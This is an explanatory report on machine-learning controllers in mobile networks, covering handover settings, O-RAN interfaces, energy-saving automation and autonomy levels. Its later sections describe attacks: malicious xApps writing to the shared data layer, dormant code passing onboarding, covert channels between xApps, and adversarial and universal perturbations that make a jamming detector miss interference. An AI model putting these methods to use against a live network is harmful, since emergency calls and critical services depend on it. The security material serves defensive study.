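# Risks from machine learning in the control and orchestration of telecom networks

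## How a mobile network is controlled

A mobile network is the system of radio transmitters and central computers that carries calls and data between phones and the rest of the world. Operators constantly adjust it with software that turns transmitters off at night to save power, moves phones from crowded transmitters to quieter ones, and divides radio capacity between groups of customers. Engineers used to write all the rules this software follows, and much of it still works that way. A growing part uses machine-learning models trained on past measurements or by trial and error. Operators have also recently started using agents built on language models to diagnose faults and propose or make changes. These systems can go wrong because an attacker deceives them, their objective rewards the wrong thing, or one bad change sets off others. The damage depends on which parts of the network the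 software can read and which it can alter.

### One phone call

A mobile network has two parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and radio equipment that connect phones to the operator. The core network consists of the central systems that register users, check identities, and route calls and data. The basic unit of the RAN is the cell, which is the area one transmitter covers on one frequency and the radio capacity it provides there. A mast usually carries several cells.

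When a woman in a moving car calls a friend, her phone has already compared the cells around it, picked a strong one and registered with the core. A core function called the access and mobility management function (AMF) handles the registration. It has the operator's subscriber systems confirm that the SIM card is genuine, and it tracks the phone's approximate location. When she dials, the phone requests a connection from its cell and sends the call request through the base station to the core, where a voice system looks up the friend's number. If the friend's phone is idle, the AMF has the cells near its last known position broadcast a message that wakes it. Once the friend answers, the woman's phone sends each fraction of a second of speech as a data packet. The packet travels by radio to her base station, then to a core gateway called the user plane function, and out through the base station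 serving the friend's phone.

ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) describes a base station split into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit. It is the European standards body's edition of a specification by the O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry group behind Open RAN, in which operators build a radio network from different vendors' equipment joined by open interfaces. The radio unit, at the mast, sends and receives the signal. The distributed unit behind it repeatedly allocates radio capacity to the phones in the cell, at intervals well under 10 milliseconds. The central unit manages each phone's connection and the links to the core. It also moves the phone from one cell to the next as the caller travels, a step called a handover, and the call drops if this happens much too early or too late.

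### The settings that software can change

A control parameter is a network setting that software can change. Only a few of them matter for most of what follows.

Transmit power and antenna tilt both affect how large an area a cell covers. More power extends coverage but also adds interference in neighbouring cells on the same frequency. Pointing the antenna further down makes the covered area smaller. As Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, changing the tilt alters the cell's footprint and therefore the number of phones that the cell and its neighbours must serve.

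Radio capacity is divided into resource blocks, small portions of the frequency band that the distributed unit assigns to phones for a short time. A wide 5G channel has 273 of them, the number used for the simulated cells in *When Simple Is Enough* (2026), a comparison of handover controllers. An operator can reserve a share of the blocks for a slice, which is a part of the network set aside for one type of service with its own performance promises. A slice with 20 per cent of 273 blocks has about 55. ETSI's technical specification TS 104 226 describes software that monitors how many blocks each slice uses, raises the share of a slice whose throughput is falling and lowers the share of one that leaves its blocks idle.

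Software can also switch a cell off to save electricity. Base stations and their radio components account for most of the power that cellular networks use, according to the tutorial *Understanding O-RAN* (2022). While a cell is off, neighbouring cells, or another cell on a different frequency at the same mast, have to cover its area.

### The handover rule

The last of these parameters, the handover offset, needs some arithmetic. The phone regularly measures the signal strength of its serving cell and of the neighbours. In simplified form, it becomes a candidate for handover when

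$$M_n + O_n > M_s + H$$

where $M_n$ is the neighbour's signal, $M_s$ the serving cell's signal, $O_n$ an offset that the operator sets for that neighbour, and $H$ a margin. The condition must hold without a break for a set period, the time-to-trigger, so that a momentary fade does not move the phone. The margin is the sum of a general offset and a "hysteresis" that guards against switching back and forth. Tokuyama (2026), in *Dynamic Modeling of Target Cell Location for Mobility Robustness Analysis*, gives the permitted ranges as −15 to 15 decibels for the first and 0 to 15 for the second. (Decibels are logarithmic: 10 dB means ten times the power, and 8 dB a little over six times.)

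Suppose the serving cell arrives at −100 dBm and the neighbour at −94 dBm. With a margin of 8 dB and no offset, the neighbour would need to exceed −92 dBm, so the phone stays. If a controller raises the neighbour's offset to 3 dB, the neighbour counts as −91 dBm and the condition holds. If it still holds at the end of the time-to-trigger, the phone reports this to the network, which can move the phone to the neighbour. The offset is convenient for shifting load because it can cause this handover without any change in the car's position or the radio signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoSAware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* (2025) describes it as a bias that moves cell boundaries and redistributes users while the physical channel stays the same.

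The 8 dB margin is taken from real networks. *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks* (Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues, 2025) covers 48,426 handovers, logged between August 2022 and November 2024 over more than 15,000 km of driving across the United States with phones on the three largest operators. A rule of this form triggered 60 to 70 per cent of them. In 5G, AT&T mostly required a lead of 8 dB for 640 milliseconds, T-Mobile 8 or 10 dB for the same period, and Verizon 6 or 8 dB for only 256 milliseconds. Depending on the operator, 69 to 87 per cent of the phones' reports led to no handover.

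These settings involve a trade-off. With a small margin and a short wait, a phone near a boundary switches back and forth between two cells, which engineers call ping-pong. With a large margin and a long wait, the phone stays on a fading cell until the connection fails. In Tokuyama's analysis, the waiting time with the fewest failures of both kinds depends on how densely the base stations are placed, so a value that suits a city centre may not suit a motorway. T-Mobile's 5G network alone used enough different values of general offset, hysteresis and time-to-trigger to allow 120 combinations. Nobody tunes these by hand for every pair of neighbouring cells, so a learned controller is appealing. A learned controller is any control function whose decisions come from a trained model, as well as or instead of written rules. But handover settings act on signal strength, and Ghoshal and colleagues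 found that signal strength was only weakly correlated with throughput, which is what the user notices.

The sign convention for the offset also varies. In the formula above, a positive offset draws phones towards the neighbour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) puts the offset on the other side of the inequality, so a positive value holds phones back. Copying a value of +3 dB from a system with one convention into a system with the other would push phones the wrong way.

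### Closed loops and their speeds

Operators judge the network by key performance indicators (KPIs), measured quantities such as throughput, dropped calls or load. In a closed loop, software reads the indicators, decides on a change to a setting, makes it and reads the indicators again, with no person involved between steps. Suppose one cell is running at 90 per cent of its capacity and its neighbour at 40. The software raises the neighbour's offset, phones near the boundary move over, and the next reading shows 75 and 55. The software may then raise the offset again, leave it, or reverse the change if too many connections have dropped. Its decisions depend only on the indicators it reads. A phone that has lost service altogether can't report anything until it reconnects, so if the loop measures only throughput, the average may improve after a change that cut people off.

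ETSI sorts control loops by speed. Loops under 10 milliseconds run inside the base station, such as the one that assigns resource blocks to phones. Loops from 10 milliseconds to 1 second run on the near-real-time RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform that hosts control apps and suits decisions such as handover and load balancing. Loops longer than 1 second run on the non-real-time RIC, which is part of the operator's management system and handles policies, slices and model training. Slower loops tend to have wider reach. According to *Understanding O-RAN*, a near-real-time RIC can affect service for hundreds or thousands of phones, and the non-real-time RIC can influence every part of the radio network that the management system touches.

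All of these loops run at the same time, and some act on the same thing. ETSI holds that, for a stable result, the slow loop must take significantly longer than the fast loop that handles the same use case. Otherwise the slow loop measures the network while the fast loop is still adjusting it, and corrects for a temporary state as if it were lasting. The fast loop then has to respond to that correction.

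### From self-organising networks to Open RAN controllers

Up to 3G, engineers planned these settings by hand and retuned them periodically. With 4G, the number of cells grew too large for that, and 3GPP, the body that writes the global mobile standards, introduced the self-organising network (SON), a set of automatic functions that configure, tune and repair the radio network. One SON function adjusts handover settings to prevent dropped calls. Another, load balancing, adjusts the same settings to spread traffic, and the two could already conflict in 4G. A third detects failed cells. These functions could run in the base station or centrally, in the operator's management system.

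SON functions mostly followed written rules and typically came from a single vendor, which could therefore list in advance how they would interact. Wadud and colleagues describe two changes that ended this. First, researchers replaced the rules with learned functions, in designs they called cognitive autonomous networks. The link between a setting and its effect was now inside a trained model, so nobody could list the interactions at design time. Second, Open RAN allowed any vendor to supply apps for the near-real-time RIC (xApps) and the non-real-time RIC (rApps), and the operator may not know how a given app reaches its decisions.

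The operator gains more choice and a faster way to bring new methods into the network. Much of the research applies reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and adjusts itself to raise a numerical score. Kirana, Keyela and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Enabled Open RAN*, call it the preferred method for bringing machine learning into Open RAN because it can keep adapting as traffic and interference change. However, a controller that keeps adapting may later behave differently than it did when the operator tested it.

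### Interfaces and shared data

An app can do only what its connections allow. Four interfaces in the ETSI architecture carry most of the traffic between the controllers and the network.

| Interface | What it connects | What passes over it |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Near-real-time RIC and the base station's central and distributed units | Measurements for single phones or whole cells in one direction, control actions in the other |
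| A1 | Non-real-time RIC and near-real-time RIC | Policies, background information and the management of machine-learning models |
| O1 | Operator's management system and nearly every part of the radio network | Performance data, fault reports and configuration changes |
| R1 | rApps and the platform of the non-real-time RIC | Services that the apps use or offer, including access to data |

An energy-saving rApp might receive data over R1 showing that a cell has had almost no traffic since 2 a.m., and request that the cell be switched off. The management system sends the change to the base station over O1, and the next batch of performance data shows how the change has affected neighbouring cells.

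How long a mistake lasts depends on the interface. A policy sent over A1 takes precedence over the network's standing configuration, but it is temporary and does not survive a restart of the near-real-time RIC. Configuration sent over O1 is persistent, so a bad value stays until a person or system changes it back. ETSI requires base stations to keep providing service if the near-real-time RIC fails, though perhaps with less optimisation. This requirement does not cover a RIC that keeps running and sends harmful but well-formed commands. Each base-station unit takes commands from only one near-real-time RIC, so no second RIC can counter them.

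Apps on the near-real-time RIC get much of their information about the network from the shared data layer, a store where they read network measurements and some can also write data. O-RAN Software Community's *Shared Data Layer (SDL)*, the documentation of the open-source version, describes a lightweight, high-speed interface to storage that can hold any data. *Understanding O-RAN* describes two databases behind it. One records the base-station units connected to the controller. The other has an entry for each phone, with an identity that lets an app follow the same user from one unit to another. This allows fine-grained control but also makes the store sensitive. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) lists the measurements that reach apps, including signal strength and quality, throughput, packet loss and the share of resource blocks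 in use. The platform must authenticate an app before giving it access, and roles limit what each app may see. If the operator gives a role write permission when it only needs to read, an app with that role can change the figures on which another app bases its decisions.

### What else depends on the network

Operators may one day get RIC apps from a marketplace, much as phone users get theirs. Gajjar and colleagues expect a malicious RIC app to do more harm than a malicious phone app, because mobile networks count as critical infrastructure. Emergency calls go through the same cells as video streams, under the same handover settings. Card terminals in shops, lift alarms and remote electricity meters often use a SIM card too, and many have no other connection. A two-second gap in coverage doesn't interrupt a video with half a minute buffered, but it can cut off an emergency call.

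Networks give emergency calls priority, and a phone that finds no usable cell from its own operator can place an emergency call through a competitor's network where there is coverage. But priority doesn't help when the phone has no network to connect to, and the phone switches to a competitor only if it detects that its own network is gone. If the cells stay on the air after the core network behind them has failed, as has happened in real outages, the phone may stay attached to a network that cannot complete the call.

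## What learned systems decide in networks today

Much of the machine learning software in mobile networks today only makes forecasts, such as how much traffic a cell will carry at 3 a.m. or how soon a component is likely to fail. A rule written by an engineer then turns the forecast into an action. Other systems, usually trained with reinforcement learning, choose the action themselves. The two kinds of system fail in different ways, and many products combine them.

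### Forecasting a value and choosing an action

Engineers train a forecaster on past records, such as a year of load figures for one cell, until its predictions come close to the recorded values. They can check each forecast the next day against the actual load. A forecast of 10 per cent load has no effect until a rule uses it, such as "switch the capacity cell off if forecast load is below 15 per cent". Under this rule, the worst result of a wrong forecast is that the cell is switched off at the wrong time.

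A reinforcement-learning controller has no record of right answers to learn from. As Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, point out, it needs no label for the best action in each state of the network, because it learns from how its own actions affect performance over time. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, the controller keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

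$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each correction. Suppose a cell is at 90 per cent load, its neighbour is at 40, and the controller raises the neighbour's handover offset by 1 dB. Its old estimate for that action was 5. The reward is 4, and the best estimate available in the new state is 6. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the corrected estimate is $5 + 0.1 \times (4 + 3 - 5) = 5.2$. The controller mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. An engineer can't check that choice the way she checks a forecast, because nobody sees what the other actions would have produced. The controller's choices also depend on how the reward is defined, which a separate section covers.

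Lu and colleagues list several reasons why such controllers are hard to deploy. Measurements reach them late and already averaged, the number of phones and cells keeps changing, and a controller trained in a simulator encounters conditions that were missing from the simulator. Offline reinforcement learning avoids experiments on live customers by training on logs of past decisions, but it can learn little about settings that nobody has tried.

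### The main uses

| Use | What goes in | What the model computes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving | Load, connected phones and throughput per cell | Load in the coming hours, and the throughput left if a cell sleeps | Which cells are off, and when |
| Load balancing | Load of a cell and its neighbours | Future load, or directly the best offset | Handover offsets |
| Handover tuning | Counts of dropped, late and ping-pong handovers | Expected failures at each setting | Offset, hysteresis and time-to-trigger |
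| Slice allocation | Throughput, waiting data and blocks used per slice | The blocks each slice will need | Each slice's share of resource blocks |
| Interference management | Signal-quality reports and noise levels | Whether there is interference, and of what kind | Transmit power, antenna beams or the coding of the signal |
| Anomaly and fault detection | Alarms, past KPIs, energy use | How unusual a reading is, and its likely cause | An alarm or work order, sometimes the settings of nearby cells |
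| Core network analytics | Registrations, locations and traffic reported by core functions | Statistics and predictions | Nothing directly; other core functions act on the result |

Load balancing and handover tuning can still conflict over the same offset, as they could in 4G. Slice allocation has a similar inherent conflict, because any block a controller gives to one slice is unavailable to the others.

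An anomaly detector outputs only a score, but operators increasingly connect that score to an action. China Mobile Fujian (2025), a provincial arm of the Chinese operator, first models how much electricity a base station should use given its traffic. It then flags stations that use far more power than their traffic explains, using an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and picks out points that end up alone after few splits. The system works out a probable cause, such as an energy-saving function that failed to start, and produces a new energy-saving policy along with the diagnosis. It also opens a work order for the change, accepts it and reviews it within minutes, with no person taking part.

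In the core network, the corresponding function is the network data analytics function (NWDAF), which 3GPP introduced with 5G. It collects reports from other core functions and from the management system. On request, it returns statistics about the past or predictions, such as the load on a slice or the area where a phone is likely to be. It can also flag abnormal behaviour. For example, if the SIM card in an electricity meter registers from three towns in a day, the NWDAF reports an unexpected location, and the function that sets policy for the connection may then restrict the card or end its session. The NWDAF doesn't take these actions itself, but a mistaken report can still lead to a legitimate meter being restricted or disconnected.

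### One energy-saving system, step by step

Entel Peru's *ANL Assessment and evidences* (2026) is the fullest public account of a working energy-saving system. The operator submitted it to TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers. The system, Huawei's iPowerStar, runs in the operator's management system rather than as an rApp on an Open RAN controller. It does the same job as an energy-saving rApp, with the same kind of data and at the same slow pace.

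A mast usually serves several directions, called sectors. In the scenario that Entel Peru documented, each sector has a basic cell for coverage and one or more capacity cells, on other frequencies, for extra traffic in busy hours. The system saves power by switching off the capacity cells.

It first reads the share of resource blocks in use and the number of connected users on each cell every 15, 30 or 60 minutes. It also collects the cells' configuration and performance figures. It uses past hourly data to build a curve for each sector that relates average download speed to load. An engineer sets a minimum speed, and the load at which the curve falls to that minimum is the most that the basic cell may carry alone.

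The system then predicts load through the day and marks the periods when the basic cell could carry the whole sector and stay under the ceiling. It prohibits shutdown of the capacity cells at all other times. During the permitted periods, a function called carrier shutdown turns the capacity cells off when load is low, and the basic cell takes over their phones. When the basic cell's uplink or downlink load rises past the threshold, the capacity cells come back on.

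Suppose both cells have 100 resource blocks, and a block carries about the same traffic on either. At 3 a.m. the basic cell uses 8 blocks and the capacity cell 5, so the basic cell could carry both loads at 13 per cent use. If the threshold is 25 per cent, the capacity cell can sleep. At 6:30 a.m. the first commuters push the basic cell past 25 per cent, and the capacity cell wakes. In this design the model sets the hours and the threshold, and a written rule does all the switching.

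The waking rule responds only to load on the basic cell. When the capacity cell is asleep, a phone that only it could reach has no service and adds no load anywhere, so the phone can't wake the cell it needs. 3GPP's *TSG-SA5 Meeting #148-e S5-233458*, a working draft on energy saving, provides for this case by covering capacity cells that other cells overlap only partly as well as those they overlap fully.

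The system learns by adjusting the load threshold for cell sleep once a day. It combines seven indicators into one score. In Entel Peru's example, download speed has a weight of 0.5, the rate of dropped calls 0.15, and two measures of successful connection 0.1 each. Upload speed and two handover success rates get 0.05 each. If the latest day's score is better than the past week's average by more than a tolerance, the system raises the threshold, so that cells may sleep at higher loads. If the score is worse by more than the tolerance, it lowers the threshold. Otherwise it leaves the threshold unchanged. The scores in the example week are 2.1, 2.3, 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5 and 1.9. If each day counts equally, the average is about 2.26. The last day is about 0.36 below that, so the system lowers the threshold by one step unless the tolerance is wider. Entel Peru calls the algorithm Q-learning, but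 the logic it describes is closer to hill climbing.

A fixed rule then checks the result. For each important indicator, the system takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\delta$ over the past week, and treats the indicator as worse if

$$\mu_{\text{after}} \le \mu_{\text{before}} - 2\,\delta_{\text{before}}$$

If download speed averaged 30 Mbps with a deviation $\delta$ of 2, a day at 26 Mbps or below counts as worse, and the system lowers the threshold even if the learned part proposed raising it. This is a sensible safeguard, but if $\delta$ includes the ordinary swing between night and evening, the band is wide and a moderate decline does not trigger it.

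A log from the last days of December 2025 lists more than a dozen energy-saving changes that the system's safeguard withheld because service in the cell had deteriorated. The most common reasons were a larger share of phones reporting poor signal quality, more measurements showing weak coverage, and lower download speed. Signal quality and weak coverage aren't among the seven indicators in the example score, so a controller using only that score could have missed them. Entel Peru traced one such decline to carrier shutdown and said the system would roll the change back. Because the evaluation is daily, customers in such a cell may have had worse service for many hours before the system responded.

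### What 3GPP has standardised

3GPP has mostly standardised the information that learned functions exchange and left the models to vendors. For its Release 17 study of machine learning in the RAN, it picked three uses: energy saving, load balancing and handover optimisation. Release 18, which 3GPP completed in 2024, added messages in which neighbouring base stations send each other predicted load, energy use and a phone's expected path, and report how well a phone's connection worked after a handover. Release 19 added two more uses, network slicing and the adjustment of coverage and capacity. It also brought learned models into the radio link, to choose antenna beams and locate phones.

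One vendor's base station can therefore receive a forecast from another vendor's and act on it. The standard fixes the forecast's format, but the receiving station gets little information about the model that produced it. For network management, 3GPP's *TS 28.310* (2025) sets requirements for putting a capacity cell to sleep while neighbouring cells cover its area. Hand-written rules can meet these requirements without machine learning, and did so in 4G networks.

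Controllers that run as xApps and choose actions within a second are still mostly confined to research. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report from the NGMN Alliance, an association of mobile operators, describes today's radio optimisation as SON-style automation plus analytics that help engineers, with machine learning entering gradually. According to the report, rApps often optimise individual measures in isolation. The alliance expects language-model agents to call these existing controllers as tools rather than replace them.

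Open RAN controllers are spreading. According to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026), the US operator Verizon plans to deploy Ericsson's controller platform nationwide in 2026. Verizon already runs one of its own rApps on the platform, which removes manual work from handovers between radio technologies for fixed wireless broadband customers, and it will test others.

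### Level 4 in one job, level 2 or 3 overall

TM Forum grades network automation from level 0 (manual operation) to level 5 (full autonomy). Assessors look at five activities: awareness of what is happening, analysis of the cause, the decision, its execution, and the intent, meaning the goal the system pursues. At level 3, people still oversee the decisions. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), level 4 software in "select scenarios" handles the first four activities and shares responsibility for the intent with people. At level 5, it handles all five activities in all scenarios, including setting its own intents.

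Most operators are at level 2 or 3, according to the NGMN report, published in August 2026. Yet operators have been announcing level 4 since June 2025, when TM Forum validated it for the energy-saving system of the Danish operator TDC NET. The Malaysian 5G operator DNB has reached it twice, for maintaining service quality and, according to TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026), for handling faults in the RAN. Telecoms Tech News reports that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026.

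Both statements are true because a validation covers one scenario, while NGMN's figure describes whole operators. TM Forum defines a scenario as a kind of operation combined with a part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. For example, an operator with two scenarios at level 4 and eight at level 2 could announce level 4 twice in a year, though its average is 2.4. In the TM Forum survey that Telecoms Tech News cites, only 21 per cent of respondents put themselves at level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier.

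Other surveys give lower figures. *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (Fierce Network, 2026) cites an Accenture study that places 79 per cent of operators at level 0 or 1. The consultancy Bain, which works with TM Forum on the assessment tool, puts most operators at level 1 to 2 across their whole scope. There is no agreed way to average the scenarios, so careful estimates can differ by a level or more.

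Operators have automated some network tasks much more than others. In Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, an analysis of assessments by 45 operators from 2024 to 2026, automation scores average 3.9 for energy efficiency, 2.7 for fault management and 1.9 for change management, which covers adjustments to equipment and configuration, from setting up services to network upgrades. Operators chose which scenarios to assess and mostly scored themselves, so the averages are probably too high, but the gap between 3.9 and 1.9 is too large to come from that alone. Operators let software put a cell to sleep, which it can undo within minutes, long before they let it run an upgrade.

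A validation is a review of documents. The operator answers a questionnaire, in which option A always describes the most automated way of working, and submits evidence such as screenshots and process descriptions. A TM Forum reviewer decides whether the evidence supports each answer. In TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) on Globe, an operator in the Philippines, Globe claimed a score of 3.41 for fault management in the RAN and received 3.23. The reviewer found a well-automated chain from alarm to repair order, but lowered the score after finding no business goals that the system translated into targets. The reviewer was more lenient about expired security keys, accepting option A for generating a solution even though the evidence contained no automatic remedy beyond a notice to the user.

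The nine questions for energy saving grade how much of the work the software does without people, and none covers how often the system is wrong. On execution, the top option is a system that "implements solution without human supervision". Entel Peru's system, with its daily check and rollback, was validated at 3.39, partly because engineers still confirm whether an area has met its targets. China Mobile Fujian gave itself the top option on every question, for a total of 4. A higher level is therefore not evidence of a safer system, and it can mean that the operator has removed a human check.

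People still review exceptions. Australia's NBN Co received a validated 4.0 for a system that handles atmospheric ducting, weather that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband, but the claim that it works without human intervention covers only the "standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News also cites research on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from exceptions. In *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint*, the test laboratory EANTC regards automated optimisation as experimental in most parts of a network, because mistakes can do harm and models behave unpredictably in situations that their training did not cover. "Experimental" no longer fits energy saving, since validated systems now run in live networks. The concern about unusual situations still applies, because the questionnaire does not test for them.

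### What operators report they have gained

Operators report savings in energy, labour and time. Most of the energy percentages come from the companies that sell the software, and these percentages measure different things.

The TDC NET system has been in production since May 2024. Its supplier, Ericsson (2025), reports about 5 per cent less energy per gigabyte in the part of the network that the project covers, or around 800 megawatt-hours for 2024. However, energy per gigabyte falls as traffic grows even without such a system, because a base station uses a good deal of power even when it is nearly idle. Ericsson names no comparison area or period that would separate the effect of traffic growth from that of the system.

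Kanukolanu (2026), in *Telecom has reached Level 4 autonomy in live networks*, reports that Rakuten Mobile saved about 20 per cent of RAN energy on a live Open RAN network in Japan. Kanukolanu is head of sales at Rakuten Symphony, the sister company that markets the technology. Ericsson reports about 15 per cent less radio power at Ooredoo Qatar, but that was a one-week proof of concept, and radio power is only part of what a site consumes. NGMN Alliance's *GFN Energy Efficiency Roadmap* gives a best case of 18 per cent lower average RAN energy in trials.

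These percentages can't be used to rank the products, because savings also depend on the network. A network that already switched cells off on a fixed timetable has less left to save than one that kept everything on, and a quiet rural network has more idle capacity than a crowded urban one. The fairest test would compare the learned system with a good hand-written rule in the same cells over the same weeks, and none of these reports includes that comparison.

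The largest reported savings are the least well supported. TM Forum reports that automation saved China Mobile more than 4 billion kilowatt-hours and 3,200 person-years of labour and cut its major network faults by 80 per cent, and that it saved China Telecom 1 billion kilowatt-hours. TM Forum gives no baseline or time period, and the totals cover all kinds of automation, so the share due to learned models is unknown.

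TM Forum (2025) cites individual operators in Asia that report saving thousands of person-years of work annually and making service activation more than 70 per cent more efficient. During a winter storm in January 2026 that cut power to more than a million customers, T-Mobile's automated network in the United States made about 30,000 antenna changes to keep phones connected, according to its chief technology officer, John Saw, quoted by Fierce Network. Control room staff could not make that many changes by hand during a storm, or check each one.

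## Attacks on the data and apps that learned controllers rely on

When software makes 30,000 changes during a storm, the result depends on the measurements it reads. An attacker can misdirect a learned controller by changing those measurements or corrupting the data it learns from, without touching its code or sending it a command. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack many times, but only in simulators, emulators and laboratory networks.

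Operators have suffered more ordinary breaches, in which data was stolen or exposed and no learned controller was involved. Gajjar and colleagues list a flaw at Virgin Media O2 in Britain that exposed the locations of mobile users, an intrusion at Japan's NTT Com that reached information on nearly 18,000 organisations, and malware at South Korea's SK Telecom that leaked 26.96 million user records. Weak access control caused the Virgin Media O2 flaw, and most of the laboratory attacks also start from it.

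### Who can get near a controller

A malicious app is probably the cheapest way to attack a learned controller. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) compares it with fake base-station equipment, jammers and compromised phones, all of which need more money or a more serious break-in. The app may be malicious from the start, or come from an honest vendor whose code or training data someone has tampered with. Dayaratne and colleagues assume that the app can read and write the shared data layer. They base this on a study by the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group, which noted that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation.

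Some apps need write access to do their job. An rApp that collects and averages measurements for other apps, for example, can distort the figures they receive without breaking any rule.

An app that can only read data poses a smaller risk. By comparing stored measurements with a model's outputs, it may still learn whether a particular person's phone was in the training data, and so where that person has been. It may also be able to copy the model.

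Attackers can also use interfaces to outside systems. The near-real-time RIC can share network analytics with external customers over an interface called Y1. Gajjar and colleagues describe an experiment in which an authenticated customer passed these analytics to a jammer, which then needed to transmit only at the most damaging moments and came close to the effect of constant jamming with much less energy. Other interfaces carry policies and commands. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the open-source policy servers tested did not support the usual encryption and authorisation. Operators also have a reason to leave encryption off, because on the E2 interface it adds 57 bytes to every packet and some delay, which matters to a control loop that has to finish within a second.

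Some attackers need no access to the RIC. Phones and cells supply the measurements, so anyone who controls a phone, a radio transmitter or a partner company's cell has some influence over what the controller reads.

### What a signature on an app proves

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security requirements set out how an app gets onto the platform. The vendor submits the software with a description and credentials. The operator ties the app's identifier to the credentials and provides a signed certificate, and a cryptographic check shows whether the package was altered on the way. When the app runs, it and the RIC verify each other's certificates and encrypt their connection. Besides the role-based limits on stored data, the platform can set rules based on an app's attributes, such as its function, and control which live measurements it may subscribe to. rApps go through a similar process in the operator's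 management system.

A valid signature proves who supplied the package and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the code will do. An app can contain a function that stays idle during onboarding and starts weeks later. Gajjar and colleagues cite a US government review of Open RAN security which found that dormant code, outdated libraries and hidden payloads often escape detection at onboarding. Most RICs do not monitor an app's behaviour after onboarding, and certification, covered in a later section, also takes place before deployment.

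*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of data use in Open RAN, describes a proposed remedy called runtime attestation, in which the platform compares a running app with a trusted reference. This would expose an app altered after installation, but not one that was already harmful when the operator recorded the reference, because it would still match.

Access rules can also fail because of flaws in the software that enforces them. Salim and Lin's *Open RAN* reports tests of the O-RAN Software Community's reference RIC, done in a project with the security company Trend Micro. Any xApp could shut down all the RIC's E2 services through a management function that had no access control. A message that arrived out of sequence crashed the component that connects the RIC to its base stations. An xApp could also impersonate that component and route the E2 traffic through itself.

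Balint, Thimmaraju and Schmid found a different weakness in a later version of the same software (*Covert Communication Channels in the O-RAN SC Near-Real Time RIC*). Two xApps that the operator had deliberately separated could still exchange data through a component they shared, so an xApp with permission to see sensitive data could pass it to one that lacked permission. The remedy is to authenticate and authorise each request to that component.

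Most of these are familiar software faults unrelated to machine learning. Villa and colleagues collected 27 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in Open RAN software. Errors in which a program reads or writes outside its own memory made up 11 of the 21 weaknesses associated with them. The flaws are in open-source code that vendors and researchers build on, though a commercial RIC may not share them.

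### How a small change flips a decision

An evasion attack changes a model's input while the model is in use. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the measurements it reads and $d$ the attacker's change. The attack succeeds if

$$f(x+d) \neq f(x) \quad \text{with} \quad \|d\| \le \epsilon$$

The bars stand for the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on it. In most of the experiments below, size means the largest change to any single number in the input, so a limit of 0.1 allows every number to change by up to 0.1. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer $y^*$, and the first condition becomes $f(x+d) = y^*$.

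Written rules are also sensitive to small changes, but only near a threshold. If a rule switches a cell off when load is below 25 per cent, a false reading of 24 instead of 26 switches it off, but a reading of 58 instead of 60 has no effect. A trained model combines many inputs, so small changes to all of them can add up and alter its output even when no input is close to a limit.

A simplified interference detector might multiply each of 60 inputs by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, add the results and report interference if the total is above zero. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by $60 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the total by only about 0.08. A model can therefore cope well with noisy measurements and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of the errors.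 Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

*System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an xApp that detects whether someone is jamming the signals that phones send to a cell. One version reads four KPIs over 15 time steps, for a total of 60 inputs. Another reads spectrograms, which are images of signal strength by frequency and time. If the xApp finds interference, the base station adapts its modulation and coding, the way it packs data into the radio signal, to keep errors low. Otherwise, the base station uses the fastest setting.

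A malicious xApp on the same RIC, with full knowledge of the model, altered the stored data to make jammed signals look clean. With a limit of 0.1, accuracy fell from 98 per cent to zero for the spectrogram version and from 97.9 to 3.7 per cent for the KPI version. Guessing between the two answers would be right half the time.

### Why one universal change suits a fast loop

An attacker's changes are usually most effective when computed separately for each input, but this takes time. In tests by Gajjar and colleagues, computing a single change took 1.4 seconds with one model and 4 seconds with a larger one, while an xApp has to act within a second. As a result, 64.5 per cent of spectrograms reached the xApp unaltered with the first model and 87.5 per cent with the larger one.

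A universal change avoids this. It is one fixed $d$ that flips the model's answer for most inputs:

$$\Pr\big[f(x+d) \neq f(x)\big] \ge 1 - \zeta$$

Here $\zeta$ is the share of inputs on which the attacker accepts failure. The attacker computes $d$ in advance and adds it to every measurement during the attack. A universal change exists because a model tends to be vulnerable to changes in similar directions across many inputs. In the simplified model above, the change that lowers the total depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

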